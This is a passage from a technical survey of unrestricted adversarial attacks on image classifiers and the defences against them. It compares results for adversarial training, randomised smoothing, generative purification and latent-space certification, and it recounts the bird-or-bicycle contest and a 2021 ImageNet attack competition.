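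The researchers then attacked the ordinary ResNet-50 with four methods and tested an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on the resulting images. Its error rate was 34.7% for VENOM, 36.9% for AdvDiffuser, 39.0% for AdvDiff and 53.4% for SD-NAE. If the adversarially trained network also misclassified 28% of the unattacked images, the first three attacks raised its error rate by only about 7 to 11 percentage points. The actual increase may be even smaller, because adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images.

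SD-NAE's higher rate is doubtful too. The researchers found that nearly half of the pictures from SD-NAE and AdvDiffuser were invalid, and they concluded that unless people filter out the invalid pictures, only the success rate on the attacked classifier is reliable. Even that rate seems unreliable, because an invalid picture can count as a success there too.

Editing photographs reduces this problem. When the same researchers edited 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs, the edited images looked almost identical to the originals. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 misclassified 33.1% of AdvDiff's edits, 37.9% of VENOM's, 47.0% of DiffAttack's, and 53.3% of those from an untargeted version of VENOM.

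These are all transfer rates, but Fazlija and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained network directly. They chose a ResNet-50 by Hadi Salman and colleagues, the most robust of its type on RobustBench for changes of up to 4/255. Their 2,966 photographs each showed a single ImageNet object that the network had recognised with high confidence, so ordinary errors could not inflate the results. Three colour-changing attacks and three diffusion attacks all produced images that fooled it.

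Fazlija and colleagues reasoned that any image that fools this network must exceed the usual pixel budget. That would hold for a classifier with a certificate for every photograph, but adversarial training gives no such guarantee. The ConvNeXt network from the same leaderboard lost 21 points of accuracy to changes within 4/255.

*Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* tests a newer type of robust classifier, an adversarially trained transformer called ViT-B-CvSt. It misclassified 8.4% of unedited photographs, 20.6% of those recoloured by an attack called cAdv, and 38.9% of those altered by SAE, which shifts hue and saturation. Neither attack uses a diffusion model, and both were optimised against an ordinary ViT-B. Because ViT-B-CvSt still recognised 79% and 61% of the recoloured photographs, the paper's conclusion that defences against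 norm-bounded attacks "remain ineffective" against unrestricted ones is too strong for this classifier.

### Whether norm-based training gives partial protection

Adversarial training against small pixel changes seems to help against fine noise but do little against larger changes in a picture's content. Three studies allow a rough comparison because each tested the same images on both an ordinary Inception v3 and an adversarially trained Inception network. The first two studies optimised their images against ResNet-50, and the third against Mixer-B.

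| Study | Attack | Error rate, ordinary | Error rate, adversarially trained | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues | AutoAttack (pixels) | 38.6% | 14.6% | −24.0 |
| | DiffAttack | 43.9% | 30.9% | −13.0 |
| | AdvDiff | 14.9% | 19.4% | +4.5 |
| | AdvDiff, untargeted | 42.7% | 60.1% | +17.4 |
| Collins and colleagues | PGD (pixels) | 11.8% | 8.1% | −3.7 |
| | DiffAttack | 47.1% | 43.3% | −3.8 |
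| | ACA | 53.3% | 53.1% | −0.2 |
| | NatADiff, similar class | 68.3% | 66.8% | −1.5 |
| Pan and colleagues | PI-FGSM (pixels) | 37.8% | 20.8% | −17.0 |
| | DiffAttack | 55.6% | 48.5% | −7.1 |
| | ACA | 58.6% | 60.6% | +2.0 |
| | IDATA | 60.6% | 64.4% | +3.8 |

The adversarially trained network did better against every pixel attack in the table. Against ACA, NatADiff and IDATA the difference was less than four points in either direction, and against both versions of AdvDiff it did worse. Collins and colleagues concluded that adversarial training offered no "meaningful robustness" to NatADiff. Their figures support this, because NatADiff's 1.5-point drop is no larger than the 1.8-point drop in errors on unedited photographs.

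DiffAttack is the exception among the diffusion attacks, causing a lower error rate on the adversarially trained network in all three studies. It changes only the last few denoising steps and preserves the photograph's layout, so its edits may still depend partly on fine detail. IDATA's edits are also visually small but are confined to low frequencies, which could explain why adversarial training against pixel noise didn't help.

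Pan and colleagues tested three more Inception-family networks trained on attacked images. The average error rates over all four networks were 62.8% for IDATA, 61.0% for ACA and 47.5% for DiffAttack, against 29.5% for the pixel attack DI-FGSM and 21.0% for PI-FGSM. IDATA's rate on individual networks ranged from 56.5% to 65.6%.

These Inception networks date from around 2017, and developers have since trained much more robust ones, so the comparison is better evidence about adversarial training itself than about the best current classifiers. Nobody labelled the images in the table, so some may really have changed class, which would make the two networks look more alike than they are.

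### Randomised smoothing

On ImageNet, the only certified classifiers in these tests use randomised smoothing. In the standard version, by Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter, the certificate guarantees that no change with an ℓ2 size below

r = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

alters the answer. Here σ is the standard deviation of the added noise, p is a cautious estimate of the share of noisy copies that get the most frequent answer, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations (0 for 50%, 1.28 for 90%).

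With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the guaranteed distance is 0.64, on a scale where each brightness value runs from 0 to 1. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 brightness values. Brightening all of them by one step out of 255 moves the image a distance of √150,528 / 255 ≈ 1.52, more than twice the guaranteed distance. These certificates therefore don't cover newly generated pictures either.

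Dai and colleagues tested a smoothed classifier on the images they had made to attack an undefended ResNet-50. It misclassified 38.9% of AutoAttack's images, 47.6% of AdvDiff's and 82.8% of untargeted AdvDiff's. In the *VENOM* tests, smoothed classifiers misclassified between 39.1% and 55.5% of the images generated from noise, and between 31.4% and 67.9% of the edited photographs.

Neither study lists the smoothed classifier's error rate on unattacked images next to these figures. Smoothing normally lowers accuracy because the classifier is given only noisy copies of each image, so some of these errors would probably have occurred without an attack. The AutoAttack result also suggests this, since the smoothed classifier misclassified 38.9% of the images while an undefended ViT-B misclassified only 9.3% of them.

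## Defences that use a generative model

Adversarial training and certificates that rely on pixel budgets start from existing photographs, so they offer little protection against images that a generator makes from scratch. But a defender can also use a generator to make adversarial images for training, to clean incoming images before classification, or to define the set of images over which to measure or prove robustness.

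### Training on generated adversarial images

In *Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training* (2021), Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues trained classifiers on the images from Song and colleagues' GAN search, as a reviewer of Song and colleagues' paper had suggested. On MNIST, accuracy on the GAN images rose from 12.8% to 84.5%, with similar gains on SVHN and CelebA. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by 1.1 to 1.4 points, which raised the error rate on MNIST from 0.5% to 1.8%.

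Poursaeed and colleagues blame the quality of the images. Wrong labels probably also contributed. Crowd workers confirmed the intended label for only 84% to 92% of Song and colleagues' images, so a classifier trained on the intended labels learns some wrong answers.

Generative Adversarial Training (GAT) trains the classifier on equal numbers of ordinary images and images from its own StyleGAN attack. Each attack changes only a few neighbouring layers, which varies the pictures. GAT discards any picture that takes more than 10 rounds to fool the classifier, because pictures that need many changes tend to look unrealistic.

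Accuracy on ordinary images rose from 88.9% to 89.5% on LSUN, from 95.7% to 96.2% on CelebA-HQ and from 96.1% to 96.5% on CIFAR-10. These gains are so small that only repeated training runs could confirm them. By contrast, training on weak norm-bounded pixel attacks lowered LSUN accuracy to 88.4% with two-step attacks and 87.8% with five-step attacks.

Poursaeed and colleagues then tested several LSUN classifiers with attacks that most of the classifiers had not been trained against. Each row of the table is a classifier, and each column after the second gives its accuracy under one attack. The spatial attack shifts pixels slightly, and the perceptual attack limits changes to the image using a neural-network measure of similarity.

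| Trained on | Ordinary images | StyleGAN attack | PGD | Spatial | Recolouring | Perceptual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN attack (GAT) | 89.5% | 78.4% | 39.4% | 47.8% | 52.3% | 28.9% |
| PGD | 81.2% | 6.3% | 56.7% | 5.1% | 37.9% | 2.8% |
| Spatial attack | 76.3% | 5.4% | 3.1% | 66.0% | 4.1% | 2.2% |
| Recolouring attack | 88.6% | 4.7% | 7.3% | 0.4% | 60.7% | 1.7% |
| Perceptual attack | 72.4% | 18.3% | 40.1% | 46.3% | 42.5% | 30.1% |

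Training a classifier on one type of attack (PGD, spatial or recolouring) mostly protected it against that type alone. GAT protected against a wider range of attacks, but did 17 points worse under PGD than training on PGD did.

Training on the perceptual attack was nearly as accurate as GAT on the three attacks that neither classifier had trained on (PGD, spatial and recolouring), averaging 43.0% against GAT's 46.5%. The paper reports a wider gap on unseen attacks, 36.5% against 42.1%, but each of those averages covers a different set of attacks. GAT has a larger advantage on ordinary images, where its accuracy is 17 points higher.

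The 78.4% under the StyleGAN attack probably reflects a limit on the number of rounds, and a more patient attacker would do better.

### Combining latent and pixel attacks

In *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness*, Lin, Lau and colleagues (2020) tested whether training on latent changes alone is enough to make a classifier robust. They trained a StyleGAN on photographs from ten broad ImageNet classes, inverted each photograph to a latent vector w, and replaced it with the generator's reconstruction, g(w). The generator could therefore produce every image in the dataset exactly. The dataset had 69,480 training images and 7,200 test images.

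Their method, dual manifold adversarial training (DMAT), chooses the classifier's weights to minimise the sum over all training images of

max L(f(g(w) + δ), y) + max L(f(g(w + λ)), y)

where f is the classifier, y is the correct label and L is the loss. The first term finds the worst pixel change δ, up to 4/255 per brightness value. The second finds the worst latent change λ, up to 0.02 per entry. The table gives accuracy on the test images. The last column averages over seven attacks that no classifier trained on, including simulated fog and snow, JPEG compression and ℓ2-bounded noise.

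| Trained on | Ordinary images | PGD | Latent attack | Unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 74.7% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| Pixel attacks | 73.3% | 38.9% | 7.2% | 34.3% |
| Latent attacks | 78.1% | 0.3% | 27.5% | 18.0% |
| Both (DMAT) | 78.0% | 37.9% | 20.5% | 40.9% |

Latent training raised ordinary accuracy but gave almost no protection against PGD, because the generator never produces the fine noise that PGD adds. Training with both attacks kept the gain in ordinary accuracy and lowered accuracy under PGD by only one point. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that balances ordinary accuracy against robustness. Adding latent attacks to it raised ordinary accuracy from 69.9% to 73.2% but lowered accuracy under PGD by 3.5 points, from 46.1% to 42.6%.

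The 0.3% under PGD seems to conflict with GAT's 39.4%, since GAT also trains on generated images. The difference is probably because Poursaeed and colleagues attacked StyleGAN's noise inputs as well as its styles, while Lin and colleagues changed only w. The noise inputs control fine detail, so some of GAT's training images contained changes similar to those of a pixel attack. The PGD attack on GAT may also have been weaker.

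Even with DMAT, four out of five test images fooled the classifier under the latent attack. Lin and colleagues assume that a latent change of 0.02 never alters the correct label and report no human check of this.

### Cleaning the input

Defense-GAN, an early purification method that Pouya Samangouei, Maya Kabkab and Rama Chellappa introduced in 2018, searches for the latent vector z that minimises

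‖G(z) − x‖²

where x is the incoming image and G is a GAN's generator. The classifier then receives G(z) instead of x. If an attacker has added speckle that the GAN cannot draw, the reconstruction leaves it out.

Reconstruction does not help if x came from the generator in the first place. The distance is then zero at the vector that produced x, so a perfect search returns the attacker's picture unchanged. *Metrics and Methods for Robustness Evaluation of Neural Networks with Generative Models* (Buzhinsky, Nerinovsky and Tripakis, 2020) describes how another team broke Defense-GAN in a similar way, by searching the latent space for a misclassified image while limiting its pixel distance from the original. *Adversarial Detection by Latent Style Transformations* (Wang, Nepal and colleagues, 2020) points out that reconstruction is also slow for large pictures, and proposes a detector instead.

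DiffPure, which Weili Nie and colleagues introduced in 2022, adds a moderate amount of noise to the incoming image and then runs a diffusion model's usual denoising steps from that point.

A simplified example shows which changes survive this. Suppose that the values that images take along some direction follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance v. Adding noise gives x_t = α·x + β·n, as in training. If the attacker shifts x by δ, the denoised value shifts on average by

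δ · α²v / (α²v + β²)

With α² = 0.9 and β² = 0.1:

- Images differ a lot in overall brightness. If v = 1 for brightness, 90% of the shift survives.
- Images hardly differ in how much of a one-pixel checkerboard pattern they contain. If v = 0.0001 for that pattern, 0.09% of the shift survives.

Pixel attacks mostly add fine patterns that photographs rarely contain, so purification works well against them. Generated adversarial images vary in pose, colour and background, as ordinary pictures do, and denoising leaves most of this variation in place. Adding more noise would remove more of it, but would also remove the same kind of detail from harmless photographs. At a noise level of α² = β² = 0.5, only half of a brightness shift remains.

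The AdvDiff paper tested DiffPure on its ImageNet pictures. The table gives the share of attacked pictures that a ResNet-50 misclassified, with no human check of the labels.

| Attack | No defence | After DiffPure |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack (pixels) | 95.1% | 22.2% |
| DiffAttack | 92.8% | 30.6% |
| Song and colleagues' search, with BigGAN | 96.8% | 40.1% |
| AdvDiff | 99.8% | 41.6% |
| AdvDiff, untargeted | 99.5% | 75.2% |

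A WideResNet-50-2 gave the same ranking. AutoAttack started from diffusion-generated images, so its 22.2% already includes any ordinary errors on such images. AdvDiff's extra 19 points are therefore probably due to the attack.

Some of these points may still come from pictures that really changed class, which purification cannot undo.

Two older defences, HGD and NRP, clean images with a trained denoising network. HGD let through 17.8% of AdvDiff's pictures and 20.5% of AutoAttack's, while NRP let through 45.2% and 39.4%, respectively. Both let through more than half of the untargeted pictures.

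AutoAttack's success rate after DiffPure was 22.2%, far below the 79.4% in Collins and colleagues' 2025 test with cropped, rotated and greyscale copies. Purification seems to remove some fine noise that simple transformations leave in place, although the two tests used different images and settings.

All the pictures in the DiffPure table were made to attack the undefended ResNet-50. An attacker who knows about the purifier could include its denoising steps in the search, as latent attacks on photographs do when they compute gradients through a diffusion model. The error rates after DiffPure therefore probably understate what such an attacker could achieve.

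### Measuring robustness in latent space

Buzhinsky and colleagues used generators to compare classifiers. They trained a separate generative model for each class, so that any latent vector given to the "church" model should produce an image of a church. They then measured how far an attacker has to move a latent vector to change the classifier's answer. They expressed this distance as the root-mean-square change per entry, a scale on which a typical latent vector has length 1.

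Moving a vector in a random direction usually makes it longer, and generators handle unusually long vectors badly. Buzhinsky and colleagues therefore model a random change as

l′ = (l + ε·n) / √(1 + ε²)

where l is the original vector, n is standard normal noise and ε sets its strength. If l is also standard normal, then so is l′. The attack follows the same rule by shrinking the vector before it searches for the worst change. At ε = 0.5, the vector shrinks by 10.6%.

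They use this to define two main measures: the average size of the smallest latent change that alters the answer, and the share of images whose answer stays the same under every latent change up to a set size (0.1 in this table). The rows compare normal training with training on visibly noisy images, which gives some protection against pixel attacks.

| Task and training | Ordinary accuracy | Smallest pixel change | Smallest latent change | Withstand latent changes up to 0.1 |
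|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA gender, normal | 97.5% | 0.0041 | 0.097 | 32.8% |
| CelebA gender, noisy | 96.8% | 0.0143 | 0.096 | 31.5% |
| Bedroom or church, normal | 98.0% | 0.0031 | 0.106 | 47.3% |
| Bedroom or church, noisy | 93.5% | 0.0167 | 0.098 | 36.7% |

Noisy training made pixel attacks three to five times harder but did not help against latent attacks. Across the five classifiers that Buzhinsky and colleagues trained for each task, latent robustness increased with ordinary accuracy. Pixel robustness and latent robustness rose together only on MNIST.

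These figures are estimates from a search, not guarantees. If the search misses a smaller change that would have fooled the classifier, the classifier looks more robust than it is, as Buzhinsky and colleagues acknowledge. They restarted the search up to 12 times per image to reduce this error. Flaws in the generator, by contrast, make the classifier look less robust than it is. At ε = 0.5, about half of the altered CelebA faces contained visible artefacts, and a classifier's mistake on a distorted face is weaker evidence of poor robustness.

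They also measured accuracy on reconstructed images, which is similar to using Defense-GAN when there is no attacker. Reconstruction changed accuracy by at most a point on CelebA and lowered it by 0.2 to 1.7 points on LSUN. But each reconstruction used the generative model for the image's true class, which a defender would not know, so real purification could lower accuracy more.

### Certificates over a learned set of changes

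Pixel certificates do not cover generated pictures. Poursaeed and colleagues found that a smoothed ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 63.1% on ordinary images to 21.7% on pictures from their style attack. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, move the certificate into latent space. They need pairs of images, such as a photograph and a foggy version of it. From these they train a conditional variational autoencoder, in which an encoder summarises the change as a latent vector z and a generator g applies it to the clean image. The set of permitted changes to an image x is then

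S(x) = {g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε}

Wong and Kolter prove that, with good training, this set contains a close copy of each real altered image and gives those images a high probability. The proof does not rule out strange extra images. They illustrate this with an error that is zero except for a narrow spike of height a and width 2/a². For a = 100, the error reaches 100 at the peak but adds at most 0.004 to the average, so it would barely affect training. The set could therefore contain a few images that no longer show the original class.

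The defence certifies an image by applying randomised smoothing to z instead of to the pixels. It draws 10,000 random latent vectors with standard deviation σ, uses the generator to apply each one to x, and classifies the results. The certified radius r comes from the same formula as in pixel smoothing, but it is a distance in latent space.

Each certificate guarantees that, for every latent vector s shorter than r, the most frequent answer over the images g(s + z, x) is the same as over the images g(z, x). The chance that a certificate is wrong is at most 0.1%.

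The guarantee assumes that the generator starts from the original image x, but a deployed classifier receives only the altered image, so smoothing starts from that instead. Predictions from the two starting images are sure to match only if applying two changes in a row has the same effect as adding their latent vectors. This is roughly true of small rotations but not of fog followed by blur.

Wong and Kolter tested this on CIFAR-10 with 12 kinds of corruption, including blur, snow and JPEG compression. They chose radii of 2.7, 3.9 and 10.2 to match the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the lengths of the corruptions' latent vectors. With the most smoothing, σ = 3.19, the classifier classified 86.7% of ordinary images correctly. They could certify 39.4% of images at radius 3.9 and none at 10.2.

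They also report 86.7% at radius 2.7, which is probably a mistake. At this σ, a radius of 2.7 requires about 80% of the noisy copies to agree, and a radius of 3.9 about 89%. If 86.7% were right, every correctly classified image would have had at least 80% agreement, yet nearly half of all images would have fallen between 80% and 89%. The true figure must lie between 39.4% and 86.7%.

### Images outside the generator's range

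Each of these defences depends on what its generator can produce. Lin and colleagues also tested their classifiers on the original photographs, which lie slightly outside StyleGAN's range, instead of its reconstructions. DMAT still had a higher average accuracy on six unseen attacks than training on pixel attacks alone, at 41.3% against 35.1%. This average excludes a seventh attack, based on the ℓ1 norm, because its figures match those for the reconstructions to two decimal places in four of five rows, which is probably a copying error. Under PGD, DMAT did slightly worse, at 34.6% against 37.3%.

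On unattacked photographs, DMAT scored 74.7% and normal training 67.2%. This comparison exaggerates DMAT's benefit, because the normally trained classifier was also trained only on reconstructions. The photographs are also close to the generator's range, since they come from the same ten classes that StyleGAN learned.

Wong and Kolter held back three corruptions from training: Gaussian blur, spattered droplets and a change in colour saturation. A classifier trained on adversarial changes in latent space got 89.9% of images with these corruptions right, compared with 68.1% for a normally trained classifier. Each of the three resembles a corruption that the generator had learned, such as another kind of blur. The smoothed classifier with σ = 3.19, the setting with the strongest certificates, scored 65.0%, which was worse than normal training.

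Wong and Kolter's set S(x) depends on an original image x, so it is undefined for an image made from scratch. Purification does not need an original, but an attacker can get past it with a different type of generator from the purifier's. After purification with DiffPure, which uses a diffusion model, adversarial images from BigGAN fooled the classifier almost as often as those from AdvDiff, which also uses a diffusion model.

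None of the four studies of training, measurement and certification tested its classifiers against attacks that used a different generator from the defender's. An attacker today could use Stable Diffusion, which can make far more kinds of picture than a StyleGAN trained on LSUN scenes, cars and cats. A defender could train on images from several generators, but the attacker would need only one that the defender had left out. GAT's results give some idea of how far accuracy might fall. Its classifier got 78.4% of images right under the StyleGAN attack it had trained on, but between 28.9% and 52.3% under the four attacks it had not trained on.

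## The bird-or-bicycle contest

Researchers who propose a defence usually choose the attacks that test it. In September 2018, Tom Brown and five other researchers proposed a contest in which other people would choose the attacks. Brown, Nicholas Carlini, Chiyuan Zhang, Catherine Olsson and Ian Goodfellow worked at Google Brain, an AI research group at Google, and Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI. Defenders would build a classifier that tells birds from bicycles, and attackers would win money for a single clear picture that the classifier confidently mislabelled.

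The organisers ran a warm-up with fixed attacks, but the full contest seems never to have opened.

### Why zero mistakes on a two-class task

Brown and colleagues wanted to measure worst-case performance, because a classifier with high average accuracy can still make absurd errors with high confidence. Their examples include a self-driving car whose vision system wrongly reports, with high confidence, that nobody is standing in front of it, and a home assistant that mishears its owner and sends a private message to the wrong person. If the assistant could detect its own uncertainty, it could ask the owner first. Brown and colleagues therefore let a classifier decline to answer but allowed no confident mistakes.

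A low error rate would not be enough, because an attacker needs only one picture that the classifier gets wrong. Suppose a classifier misclassifies one in 100,000 ordinary bird photographs, an error rate that a normal test set would be unlikely to reveal. The contest rules required a defence to process at least one image per minute on a P100, a graphics card of the time. Even at that speed, an attacker with one card could try 129,600 photographs in 90 days and would have a 73% chance of finding at least one mistake. An attacker would need less time if the classifier were faster or the search were cleverer.

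The organisers chose birds and bicycles to meet three conditions:

- People can reliably label any picture they see.
- Existing classifiers can reach perfect accuracy on ordinary test photographs.
- Nobody can solve the task with a hand-written program.

The first condition excluded most of ImageNet, because it includes many dog breeds. The third excluded tasks such as reversing a string of letters, because the organisers wanted to study the security of machine learning. Brown and colleagues concede that a classifier may be able to avoid all confident mistakes only on unambiguous tasks like telling birds from bicycles.

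The contest let attackers use any image because a classifier that withstands small pixel changes may still fail on a slightly rotated picture. In *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, Brown and Olsson (2018) told attackers they could photograph birds, render them with 3D software, combine pictures in an image editor or produce new ones with a generative model. Human judges would label every submitted picture, so its source did not matter.

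### The proposed rules

A defence answers "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". Write f(x) for its answer on an image x, and o(x) for the label when every human judge agrees on one. The defence survives as long as

f(x) = o(x) or f(x) = abstain

for every image x that has such a label. One exception breaks it.

A classifier that always abstained would satisfy this condition, so the organisers kept a private set of clean photographs and let a defence abstain on at most 20% of them. In one place they describe this requirement as 80% accuracy on the private set, which would permit some outright errors. In another they describe it as perfect accuracy on 80% of the set, which is closer to the purpose of the contest.

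The 20% limit applies only to the clean photographs. Brown and colleagues allow a defence to abstain on every adversarial image, by any mechanism. A developer could therefore train a second network to recognise photographs that look like the private set, and make the classifier abstain on everything else. Generated pictures would then rarely break the defence, even if the classifier was no better at recognising birds. Attackers could respond by looking for misclassified photographs in the same style. The organisers also reserved the right to run extra tests for defences that had overfitted to the private images.

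Attackers would get the trained model and all the code for training and running it, so they could run a white-box search on their own computers and upload only pictures that already fooled the classifier. Defenders had to submit readable code in a common framework, and a review board could reject code that hid how the model worked. A new defence also had to withstand every adversarial picture from earlier rounds.

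The contest had no end date. Each Friday at midnight the organisers would close submissions of attacks for the week, publish all the attacks and send them to the human judges. They would publish each new defence by the end of the week after it was submitted. Because people had to look at every picture, a team could submit at most ten attacks a day, and only if a member had published a preprint or the review board had approved the team.

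Half the prize pool would go to the first defence to survive 90 days after "staking", which meant attaching a small cash reward for whoever broke it. Every few weeks the review board would stake the defences it thought had a chance. Any other team could stake its own defence with its own money and would get the money back if nobody broke it. The other half of the pool would go to the attackers, and teams that broke the same defence in the same week would split the reward. The proposal did not specify the size of the pool.

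A defender who thought a winning picture was ambiguous could appeal. The review board would then ask more people to label it or decide the matter itself. Attackers could appeal against a rejection only in exceptional cases, since they could easily upload a similar picture. Before paying the main prize, the board would recheck every submitted picture to confirm that the judges' rejections were correct, so that a defence could not win because its judges had been too strict.

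### The human check

At least three people would judge each picture. They would first say whether it contained a bird anywhere, and then whether it contained a bicycle. Toys, drawings and other depictions counted for these two questions. The possible answers were "definitely yes", "definitely no" and two unsure answers, one leaning yes and one leaning no. A judge who chose a "definitely" answer also had to be confident that no other judge would guess the opposite.

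If one object was definitely absent and the other might be present, the judge would mark the pixels of the largest bird or bicycle and then check three statements about it:

1. The whole object lies inside the picture.
2. Nothing covers any part of it.
3. It is a real bird or bicycle, not a painting, a sculpture or a toy. A photorealistic rendering also passes.

The object also had to take up at least half of the image. For a bicycle, this depends heavily on whether the gaps between the spokes count, which the instructions don't specify. The organisers would accept a picture only if it passed all the other tests and every judge was sure about both objects. They planned to publish each judge's answers under an anonymous ID.

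How many valid pictures would unanimity throw away? Suppose that each judge is certain about 95% of the valid pictures, independently of the others. Three judges then accept

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.86

or 86% of them, and five judges would accept 77%. Losing one valid picture in seven costs an attacker little. Someone with two different pictures that fool the same classifier would get at least one past three judges 98% of the time.

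Mistakes in the other direction are more dangerous. Suppose that each judge wrongly accepts an ambiguous picture 10% of the time. All three then accept only one such picture in 1,000. But a team that submits ten a day for 90 days submits 900, and the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.999^900 ≈ 59%

A defence would then be more likely than not to lose to a bad picture, if the classifier gave each one the opposite label from the judges, so the design depends on the right to appeal. In practice the judges' doubts would be correlated, because a picture that confuses one person tends to confuse others. This would raise the share of valid pictures that pass, but also the share of bad ones.

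### The warm-up

Before putting up prize money, the organisers wanted to know whether anyone could beat a few fixed attacks on this easy task. The project's page on GitHub, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, lists three:

- SPSA makes 1,000 images within an ℓ∞ budget. It estimates the classifier's gradient from its scores.
- The boundary attack makes 100 images within an ℓ2 budget. It uses only the classifier's label.
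- The spatial attack makes 1,000 images by trying a grid of rotations and shifts and looking for one that fails.

The leaderboard for birds and bicycles also has a column for common corruptions, such as blur and noise. All its figures are accuracies at 80% coverage, which means the classifier can abstain on a fifth of the images.

| Defence | Date | Clean | Corruptions | Spatial | SPSA | Boundary |
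|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet trained on ImageNet, no defence | September 2018 | 100.0% | 99.2% | 92.2% | 1.6% | 4.0% |
| ResNet trained on the contest's extra images, no defence | October 2018 | 98.8% | 74.6% | 49.5% | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| TRADESv2 | January 2019 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.5% | 100.0% | 95.0% |
| LLR_ADV_TRAIN | December 2019 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

The undefended networks did very well on clean photographs and failed almost completely against the two pixel attacks. Rotations and shifts did much less harm to the network trained on ImageNet, probably because it had seen more varied pictures. An early version of *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, from September 2018, gives the second network a score of 12.8% against SPSA instead of 2.5%, so either the network or the attack changed within weeks.

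The organisers also set up a version with two classes of MNIST digits. In this version, a network adversarially trained on pixel changes scored 19.6% against SPSA and 0% against both the boundary attack and the spatial attack, which rotates images.

Hongyang Zhang and Xin Li submitted TRADESv2. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) describes a ResNet-50 trained for the contest's task on 30,000 images, using a version of TRADES that also covers spatial changes. The paper shows pictures of bicycles that the boundary attack altered to try to fool this network. The network still classified them as bicycles, although they had obvious features of birds. In the full contest, some judges might have rejected such pictures as ambiguous.

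Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato submitted the entry with 100% in every column. Uesato had also helped to develop the SPSA attack. The entry's name appears to refer to local linearity regularisation, a training method that *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) introduces. The method starts from how far the classifier's loss ℓ departs from a straight line near a training image x:

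γ = max |ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δ·∇ℓ(x)|

where δ ranges over all pixel changes within the budget. It follows that no permitted change can raise the loss above

ℓ(x) + |δ·∇ℓ(x)| + γ

Training penalises γ and the size of the gradient term at the δ where the loss departs most from the line. If the loss on a clean picture is 0.05 and the other two terms never exceed 0.1 each, the loss is at most 0.25. The classifier then gives the right class at least about 78% confidence, and with two classes anything above 50% is enough. The method gives no guarantee, because it looks for the worst δ with a short gradient search that can miss it. The bound covers only pixel changes, so it does not explain the perfect score on rotations.

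A perfect score on these tests also falls far short of the contest's standard. A classifier with a true error rate of about 0.3% on attack images would still have a 5% chance of making no errors on 1,000 of them. At that rate, an attacker in the full contest who could try thousands of pictures would expect to find several errors. The boundary attack test has only 100 images, so even a classifier with a 3% error rate would have a 5% chance of a perfect score.

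### A defence that solves nothing

Brown and colleagues expected people to beat the warm-up with tricks, and they published one themselves. It takes an ordinary classifier, adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to the input, and replaces the output scores with exactly 1 for the top class and 0 for the other.

The second change defeats SPSA. Suppose a small change to the pixels lowers the classifier's confidence in "bird" from 0.990 to 0.985. SPSA would normally use this difference to identify a promising direction. With the defense's second change, the score is 1 both before and after the pixels change, so the estimated gradient is zero and the attack has no direction to follow.

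The noise defeats the boundary attack, which moves in small steps along the boundary between the two classes. The noise shifts that boundary slightly on every query, so an image that seemed to be on the right side may be on the wrong side on the next one.

Neither change improves the underlying classifier. An attacker with the code could delete the rounding, compute the true gradient and average over the noise. The trick also fails against the spatial attack, which tries every rotation and shift on its grid and needs no gradient. Brown and colleagues used this example to explain why the fixed attacks could only be a first phase and the full contest had to let attackers see the model and respond to it. The TRADESv2 entry would not have qualified for the full contest as it stood, because the leaderboard lists its code as closed.

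### What happened after April 2020

In a status note from April 2020, the organisers wrote that Qin and colleagues claimed to have solved the warm-up. The organisers said they were checking the claim with their advisory board and preparing to launch the full contest. The note appears in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, a copy of the project page on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. A software listing updated in December 2025 gives 17 September 2020 as the date of the last change to the code of Brown and colleagues' project.

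The contest almost certainly never ran. There is no public announcement of a launch, no named winner and no report that anyone received a prize. The rules required the organisers to publish defences and attack images every week, so even a quiet contest would have been hard to miss. It is unclear why the organisers stopped.

Other researchers mostly stayed with pixel budgets. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write that unrestricted attacks have had some study but that the vast majority of work is on the norm-bounded problem, which remains largely unsolved. Carlini, one of the contest's organisers, is a co-author. They argue that researchers learn more from narrow, well-defined problems because they can measure progress on them. The contest kept its task narrow but removed the limits on the attacker, so people had to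 score every attack.

Google did run a different public challenge, CATS4ML, which *Adversarial Test Set for Image Classification* describes. Its organisers looked for unexpected failures of image classifiers on Open Images, which also supplied the bird and bicycle photographs. They wanted more naturally ambiguous pictures, which benchmarks tend to lack, whereas Brown and colleagues had tried to remove all ambiguity.

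### The 2021 ImageNet competition

In early 2021, the Chinese company Alibaba and Tsinghua University held a competition that did run to the end. *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2021) reports 3,007 submissions from about a hundred teams. According to the competition's page on Alibaba's Tianchi site, *CVPR-2021 AIC-VI* (2021), each team could submit five times a day, and the winner would receive $20,000.

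Only attackers could enter. They received ImageNet photographs that the target classifiers got right, and had to alter them so that the classifiers failed. They did not know which classifiers these were, so they had to rely on transfer. The organisers used 15,000 photographs, 15 from each class, and split them evenly over three stages. In the first two stages a program computed the score:

100 × A × √(1 − F/200) × √(1 − 2(L − 0.2))

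A is the share of pictures that fool the classifiers, and F is the FID between the altered and original photographs, capped at 200. L is the LPIPS distance from the originals, clipped to the range 0.2 to 0.7. An entry that fools the classifiers 80% of the time, with an FID of 50 and an LPIPS of 0.3, scores 100 × 0.8 × 0.87 × 0.89 ≈ 62.

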